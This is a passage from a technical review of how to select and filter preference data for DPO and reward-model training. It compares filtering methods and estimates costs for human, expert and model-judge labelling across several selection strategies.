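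The rule also ranks negative margins first, so it first selects pairs whose labels the selecting model contradicts. Qi, Xu and Jin acknowledge that a negative margin can mean a reversed label, and their theoretical argument covers only margins of zero or more. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, a reward model contradicted 20 to 30 percent of the labels. If the selecting model contradicts at least 10 percent of the labels, the tenth of the data that the rule selects will consist entirely of contradicted pairs. Deng and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the most negative external margins badly damaged a model, so it is surprising that this selection helped. Ranking by the absolute size of the margin would show whether the contradicted labels matter.

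### Model size, label noise or the margin

Model size affects how many hard pairs to keep. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on pairs ordered from easy to hard and estimated that the win rate peaked at 64 percent of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Size can't explain the main disagreement, though, because Gao and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on UltraFeedback, as did Qi, Xu and Jin.

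Label noise is harder to rule out. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40 percent of pairs, which didn't help, and concluded that mislabelling wasn't the main problem. But if 30 percent of those labels had been wrong, reversing them all would have made 70 percent wrong, so the test shows only that most of the labels were right. In a more precise test, they reversed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as mistakes. Win rates rose by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than with Selective DPO.

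To isolate the effect of difficulty, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed that a reward model gives the true scores. Pairs with wide gaps still worked better than pairs with narrow gaps for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest for small models and remained when they added noise to the scores. Training on the easiest fifth of the pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. Wrong labels therefore can't be the only reason that easy pairs work well.

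Which margin a study uses explains more. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between implicit and external margins, so a pair that is easy by one measure may be hard by the other. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the two often give contradictory ratings of the same data. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) favors wide reward differences, as do Wibisono and colleagues, while most of the support for small margins concerns implicit ones.

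RIP is an exception because it keeps small external margins. In the WildChat runs, both responses came from the same model, so a wide gap may often mean the prompt is unclear. When one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, a wide gap mainly reflects the models' abilities. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because RIP also worked on HelpSteer2, whose responses came from ten different models.

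Huang and colleagues combine the two margins to measure how much a model still has to learn from a pair. Such a measure would favor pairs with a wide external margin and a small implicit one, the combination that Yang and colleagues' results also pointed to. BeeS also combines the margins, but it selects pairs on which both are wide.

The share of pairs kept also matters. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback, and they warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin tested Selective DPO at a tenth, so its poor results there don't show that it fails at a half. The two papers' findings also conflict less than they seem to, because the hardest half of a dataset can contain both harmful pairs and a useful tenth of the data. No experiment here has run both rules on the same data at several shares, with a random subset at each for comparison.

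### Which filters worked on several datasets

The table compares the filters against the two baselines that matter most. A dash means the main comparisons did not include a random subset of equal size.

| Filter | Share kept | Against the full data | Against equally many random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 4% | Worse than a random 38% | About equal |
| fDPO | Falls during training | Better | – |
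| UltraMix | 190,000 pairs from five datasets | Better than the best single dataset | – |
| RIP | 23% to 50% | Better on two datasets | Better on WildChat |
| Selective DPO | 50% | Better on AlpacaEval 2.0, worse on math | Better at 50%, by a rough baseline; no better at 10% |
| Smallest implicit margins | 10% | Slightly better for DPO, slightly worse for reward models | Slightly better for DPO, better for reward models |

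RIP has the largest gains that held up on more than one dataset, with ratings from both people and a reward model, but one team ran all of those tests. The smallest-margin rule beat random choice most consistently, though its gains were much smaller. In the same experiments, Qi, Xu and Jin also tried two filters adapted from work on example answers, one based on how well the text compresses and one on variety. For DPO, neither beat a random tenth of the data on more than two of the four datasets, but for reward models every filter beat random choice on all four. ActiveUltraFeedback showed the reverse, with large gains for DPO and small ones for reward models, so a filter that works for one kind of training needs a separate test for the other.

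The more successful filters for DPO tend to keep pairs whose preferred response is good. A2, fDPO and UltraMix check this directly. RIP checks it indirectly, by requiring the preferred response to score higher than a rejected response that is already good. Lee and colleagues' best third of UltraFeedback also fits this pattern, because its responses were all fairly good and not far apart.

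## The three approaches priced on the same budget

Whether selection saves money depends mostly on who labels the data. An expert's label can cost more than 2,000 times as much as a model judge's, while the extra compute for selection costs about the same either way.

### What labels and computing cost

Few buyers of preference data publish what they paid, so most public prices for human labels come from sellers' marketing pages and are only good for rough estimates. *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs*, a guide to choosing a vendor, gives 10 to 50 cents for a general comparison and $1.50 to $8 or more for a task that needs a medical, legal or financial expert. Claru's *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains* puts crowdsourced labels at 2 to 9 cents. Second Talent quotes 50 cents to $5 per preference sample, and Digital Divide Data quotes well under a dollar to several dollars.

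Judging by crowdworker wages, 50 cents seems a reasonable price for an ordinary comparison of two answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to classify social media comments, or about $16 with the platform's fee. At that rate, 50 cents pays for just under two minutes of work, while a ten-second comparison costs 4 cents and a five-minute one costs $1.33.

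Buyers also pay for labels they can't use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and says teams can expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. If a fifth of the labels are unusable, each usable one costs a quarter more.

Model labels are far cheaper. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 comments, or about a tenth of a cent each, using OpenAI's half-price batch service. Those comments had a median length of 13 words, and comparing two full answers takes more reading, so the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback is a better guide. It scored about 1.8 million responses in 600 GPU-hours. At the $2.79 an hour that Hakimi and colleagues give for renting an Nvidia A100 GPU, scoring one response costs 0.09 cents and labelling a pair costs 0.19 cents.

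Generating the 1.8 million responses also took 600 GPU-hours, so each response cost 0.09 cents on average. That average covers thirty models, some of them very large. Hakimi and colleagues list a hosted price for Llama-3.3-70B of 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. At that price, a 500-token answer to a 200-token prompt would cost about 0.02 cents.

| | Price used below |
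|---|---|
| Expert label | $5 |
| Ordinary human label | $0.50 |
| Model judge's label | $0.0019 |
| Generated response | $0.0009 |
| GPU-hour | $2.79 |

The computing prices date from late 2025. Melikidze and colleagues used GH200 chips, which are newer than the A100 and may rent for more, so the computing costs below could easily be off by a factor of two.

### When selection pays

Selection pays when the labels it avoids are worth more than the computing it adds:

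$$(L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{selected}})\,c_{\text{label}} \;>\; c_{\text{gen}}\,\Delta G + c_{\text{score}}\,\Delta S$$

Δ*G* is the number of extra responses generated, and Δ*S* is the number of extra responses scored. Dividing the right side by the number of labels avoided gives the break-even price per label, above which selection saves money.

Suppose pair selection replaces 60,000 random labels with 10,000 chosen ones, and generates thirty responses for each of 10,000 prompts. It needs 180,000 more responses than random labelling. These cost $167, and the computing to choose the pairs costs about $14. Spread over the 50,000 avoided labels, the extra cost is 0.36 cents per label. Training on fewer pairs also saves about $84, which lowers the break-even price to 0.2 cents per label. That is far below the price of any human label and almost the same as the price of a model judge's label.

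The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *L*_random, the number of random labels that would reach the same quality. ADPO, for example, saved 30,000 labels compared with the full DPO run, but only about 4,000 compared with the run stopped early. If random choice needs no more labels than the selection rule, selection costs more than random choice at any label price.

### Sixty thousand prompts, four ways

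Consider a team with 60,000 prompts and no labels. It has four options:

- **Random labelling.** The team generates two responses to every prompt and labels all the pairs.
- **Prompt selection.** It generates the same responses, scores them all and labels the more useful half. The budget allows a day on one GPU for retraining the scoring model, about what BAL-PM needed.
- **Pair selection.** It draws 10,000 prompts at random, generates thirty responses to each and labels one pair per prompt.
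- **Filtering.** It labels all 60,000 pairs, scores them with a reward model and trains on the best 10 percent.

Training and reward-model scoring times come from the BeeS experiments, in which one pass over UltraFeedback took 36 GPU-hours. An asterisk marks a total that assumes a saving in labels found with model annotators also holds for human annotators.

| | Random | Prompt selection | Pair selection | Filtering |
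|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 120,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Labels bought | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Pairs trained on | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| GPU-hours, generation | 40 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| GPU-hours, selection | 0 | 34 | 5 | 10 |
| GPU-hours, training | 36 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Computing cost | $212 | $257 | $310 | $151 |
| **Total, expert labels** | $300,212 | $150,257* | $50,310* | $300,151 |
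| **Total, ordinary labels** | $30,212 | $15,257* | $5,310* | $30,151 |
| **Total, model judge** | $324 | $312 | $328 | $262 |

Computing costs hardly matter when people do the labeling. Pair selection adds $98 of computing, the price of 20 expert labels or about 200 ordinary ones. Even if it saved only a tenth as many human labels as it saved in simulation, it would pay for itself many times over. The main risk is that it saves none, because nobody has tested whether it reduces the number of human labels needed.

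The prompt-selection column is optimistic because no experiment has shown that choosing prompts halves the number of human labels. In the best result on recorded human judgements, BAL-PM saved one third of the labels for a model that predicts preferences. At that rate, the ordinary-label total would be about $20,300. APL's results in the 2026 retest would not justify any reduction in labels.

When a model judge does the labelling, random labelling, prompt selection and pair selection cost within $16 of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in the GPU prices. The quality of the resulting model is therefore a better basis for choosing than cost. For DPO, that favors pair selection, which gave better models than random labelling in ActiveUltraFeedback, or DeltaQwen, which did about as well there without any labels.

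Pair selection is much less attractive for training a reward model, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the original UltraFeedback data. With a model judge, that would cost about $1,300, four times as much as labelling 60,000 random pairs.

In this budget, the team generates thirty responses per prompt, and only for the 10,000 prompts it will label. Generating them for all 60,000 would raise the computing cost to about $1,800. That is still small compared with the price of human labels, but it is more than five times the total cost of random labelling with a model judge.

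Filtering saves about $60 at every label price, because it reduces only the cost of training. The team would spend $27,000 on pairs it then discards with ordinary labels, or $270,000 with expert labels. If the team downloads a labelled dataset instead, the labels and responses are free, and scoring and training cost about $39, compared with $100 for training on the full dataset.

Human annotation also limits how often a team can update the reward model, which the table doesn't show. ActiveUltraFeedback updates its reward model after every 64 labels, so collecting 10,000 labels would take 156 updates. According to the textbook, vendors typically deliver data in weekly batches over about six weeks. That schedule would allow only about six updates, and Melikidze and colleagues didn't test batches that large.

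### The GPU time in the APL retest

In the retest by Oh and colleagues, APL took 181 seconds of GPU time per cycle, 172 more than random choice. The extra time costs about 13 cents per cycle at the A100 price, but they used an H200, which probably rents for more.

It isn't entirely clear how many labels the 13 cents cover. The table in the paper gives times in seconds per query, which could mean per label. But the text defines a cycle as one round of generating and selecting data, followed by training on the new batch. If the 13 cents cover a whole cycle, with 64 pairs in a batch, the extra cost would be 0.2 cents per label instead of 13.

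The per-batch reading is much more plausible. At 181 seconds per label, a run with 10,000 labels would take three weeks on one GPU, and the paper's 81 APL runs more than four and a half years of GPU time. At 181 seconds per batch, a run would take about eight hours.

If selection adds *e* dollars for every label it buys and each label costs *p*, it has to avoid at least a share *e*/(*e* + *p*) of the labels that random choice would need:

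| Label price | If 172 seconds cover 64 labels | If 172 seconds cover one label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, $5 | 0.04% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary, $0.50 | 0.4% | 21% |
| Model judge, $0.0019 | 53% | 99% |

In the original experiments on film reviews, APL saved between 27 and 43 percent of the labels. On either reading, a saving of that size would be worthwhile with human annotators but not with a judge this cheap. With human annotators at 50 cents a label, though, the margin would be fairly thin if the 172 seconds cover only one. In most of the retest's settings, APL saved no labels and so wasn't worth paying for at any label price.

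### What counts as one label

All these calculations treat a label as one judgement of one pair, but the unit varies between experiments. In ActiveUltraFeedback, for example, the judge scores single responses. If people scored them for 25 cents each, a random pair would cost 50 cents, while a MaxMin pair would cost $7.50 because choosing it requires scores for all thirty responses.

Annotators can also record more than which response they prefer. The textbook describes them marking how strongly they prefer it, sometimes on an eight-point scale, and developers then keeping only which response won. In a long conversation, a team can collect one preference on the final reply or one on every reply. A price per "sample" could refer to any of these, which may partly explain why vendors' quotes vary.

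The choice of unit matters even more when a team wants separate labels for several objectives. One answer may be more helpful and the other safer, and a single overall preference doesn't record this. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts each judgement of a pair on one objective as one label. Its method, OGC-DPO, selects both the pairs to label and the objectives to label them on.

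For each objective *k*, OGC-DPO trains a small adapter that predicts which response the annotator will prefer. It then scores every combination of pair and objective:

$$u_k(z) = |q(z) - p_k(z)| \; \lVert \phi(z) \rVert_{V_k^{-1}}$$

Here *q* is the probability the model in training gives to the first response winning, and *p_k* is the adapter's prediction for objective *k*. The second factor is the uncertainty norm from APO and ActiveDPO, applied to the pair's gradient φ, with a separate matrix *V_k* for each objective. A label scores highly if the model seems wrong about that objective and earlier labels haven't covered the same gradient direction.

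Suppose the model gives the first response a 0.8 chance of winning, while the adapters predict 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. These predictions differ from the model's by 0.05 and 0.6. If earlier labels have covered both objectives equally well, OGC-DPO scores the harmlessness label twelve times as high as the helpfulness label and may never select the helpfulness label.

Vu and colleagues gave every method 300 labels in each of six rounds, or 1,800 in total. Each round had 3,000 candidate pairs from 1,000 prompts. Reward models provided the labels and scored the trained models. The table shows average reward with random selection and then with OGC-DPO. Rewards for PKU-SafeRLHF are on a different scale from those for the other two datasets.

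| | PKU-SafeRLHF (2 objectives) | UltraFeedback (4) | HelpSteer (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 → 10.72 | 79.69 → 80.01 | 69.46 → 69.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 → 8.71 | 78.05 → 78.70 | 69.38 → 69.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 → 9.66 | 75.22 → 75.46 | 67.86 → 67.97 |

OGC-DPO beat random choice in all nine settings, but most of its gains on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer were about the size of the variation between evaluation runs. The clearest benefit was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. There, GPT-4o chose the trained Llama model's responses over the original model's 76.4 percent of the time with OGC-DPO and 66.5 percent with random choice. Vu and colleagues compared methods at equal budgets but didn't report how many labels random choice would need to catch up, so we can't calculate a break-even price.

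This accounting puts the two older methods, ActiveDPO and APO, at a disadvantage because they label every chosen pair on every objective. A budget of 300 labels therefore covers 150 pairs with two objectives and only 60 with five. Random choice and OGC-DPO could spread the same budget over up to 300 pairs. ActiveDPO had a lower average reward than random choice in seven of the nine settings, perhaps partly because it labelled fewer pairs.

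Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs would be more appropriate if one annotation returned every objective's label at once. The reward model they used for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer does this, producing all its scores in one pass. The same is partly true of human annotators, because much of their work is reading the responses. Suppose reading a pair takes 60 seconds and each judgement another 10. In 350 minutes, an annotator could label 300 pairs on one objective each, which gives 300 labels, or 190 pairs on all five objectives, which gives 950. Under these assumptions, a method that collects labels one at a time would have to make each label about three times as useful to match labelling all five objectives together.

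Separate labels for each objective can still be worth paying for. When Vu and colleagues stopped OGC-DPO from selecting pairs on which the objectives disagreed, average reward fell in all nine settings. Such pairs made up more than half of its selections on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer. Collecting only overall preferences would mean paying to label these pairs without recording how the objectives disagreed.

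### Labelling everything with a model

A team that can't afford to have people label everything could also have a model do it. Hakimi and colleagues compared this with active learning for classifying whether German TikTok comments expressed hostility to immigrants. They first used a language model to narrow 278,000 comments to 25,974 about immigration. Crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of those, and GPT-5.2 labelled them all. Hakimi and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the labels and tested the classifiers against the crowdworkers' majority verdicts.

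The table gives results for one classifier, ModernGBERT, averaged over ten runs. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives hostile and other comments equal weight.

| Training labels | Number | Label cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, random comments | 530 | $44 | 0.677 |
| People, most uncertain comments | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| People, all available | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2, the same 3,800 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
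| GPT-5.2, nearly the whole pool | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

Choosing the most uncertain comments helped this classifier, but none of the four selection rules reliably beat random choice across classifiers and sources of labels. Labelling nearly the whole pool with GPT-5.2 gave a better result than any human-labelled set and cost less than 530 human labels. The same was true of two of the other three classifiers. The exception, german-bert, scored 0.740 with 3,800 human labels and 0.718 with GPT-5.2's labels.

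The human costs in the table are probably too high. Hakimi and colleagues divided their total of $416 by 5,000 comments, which gives 8.3 cents each. But the 1,200 comments used for testing received three to six judgements each. The crowdworkers made 8,150 judgements at about 5 cents each, so the 3,800 training labels cost roughly $194 rather than $316. On that estimate, GPT-5.2 was about seven times cheaper for the whole pool, instead of eleven.

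The quality of the cheap labels depended on the prompt. Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same two questions as the crowdworkers, which were whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively. When they asked for a single overall verdict instead, ModernGBERT's score with 3,800 labels dropped from 0.760 to 0.710, below its score with human labels. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to catch by reviewing uncertain cases.

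The result may only partly apply to preference data. GPT-5.2 matched the crowd's verdict on 84.4 percent of the test comments, while the ActiveUltraFeedback judge agreed with people on only 62.7 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons. Hakimi and colleagues also point out that the advance filtering may have reduced the benefit a selection rule could add. Still, the study tested its classifiers against human judgements, which few of the preference experiments do. It suggests that a team considering human labels for a selected subset should also price a model judge for the whole pool. In the 60,000-prompt project, that would cost $112, compared with $5,000 for 10,000 ordinary labels. The team would still need some human labels to check the judge.

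### Costs, assumptions and evidence

| | Cost reduced | Cost added | Key assumption | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt selection | Labels, and training on them | Scoring the whole pool and retraining the scoring model; some rules also generate many extra responses | The rule finds gaps in the model's knowledge that a random sample of the same size would miss | BAL-PM needed a third fewer recorded human labels than random choice to predict preferences |
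| Pair selection | Labels, and training on them | Many more responses per prompt, and a reward model to score them | Pairs that work well with a model judge also work well when people give the labels | With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by Melikidze and colleagues' new rules beat 60,000 random pairs, using a model judge |
| Filtering | Training only, unless the filter can run before labelling | Scoring every labelled pair | The pairs the filter discards are wrong or unhelpful, not just unusual | Models trained on BeeS's tenth of the data beat those trained on a random tenth by 5 to 10 points in five settings, judged by a model |
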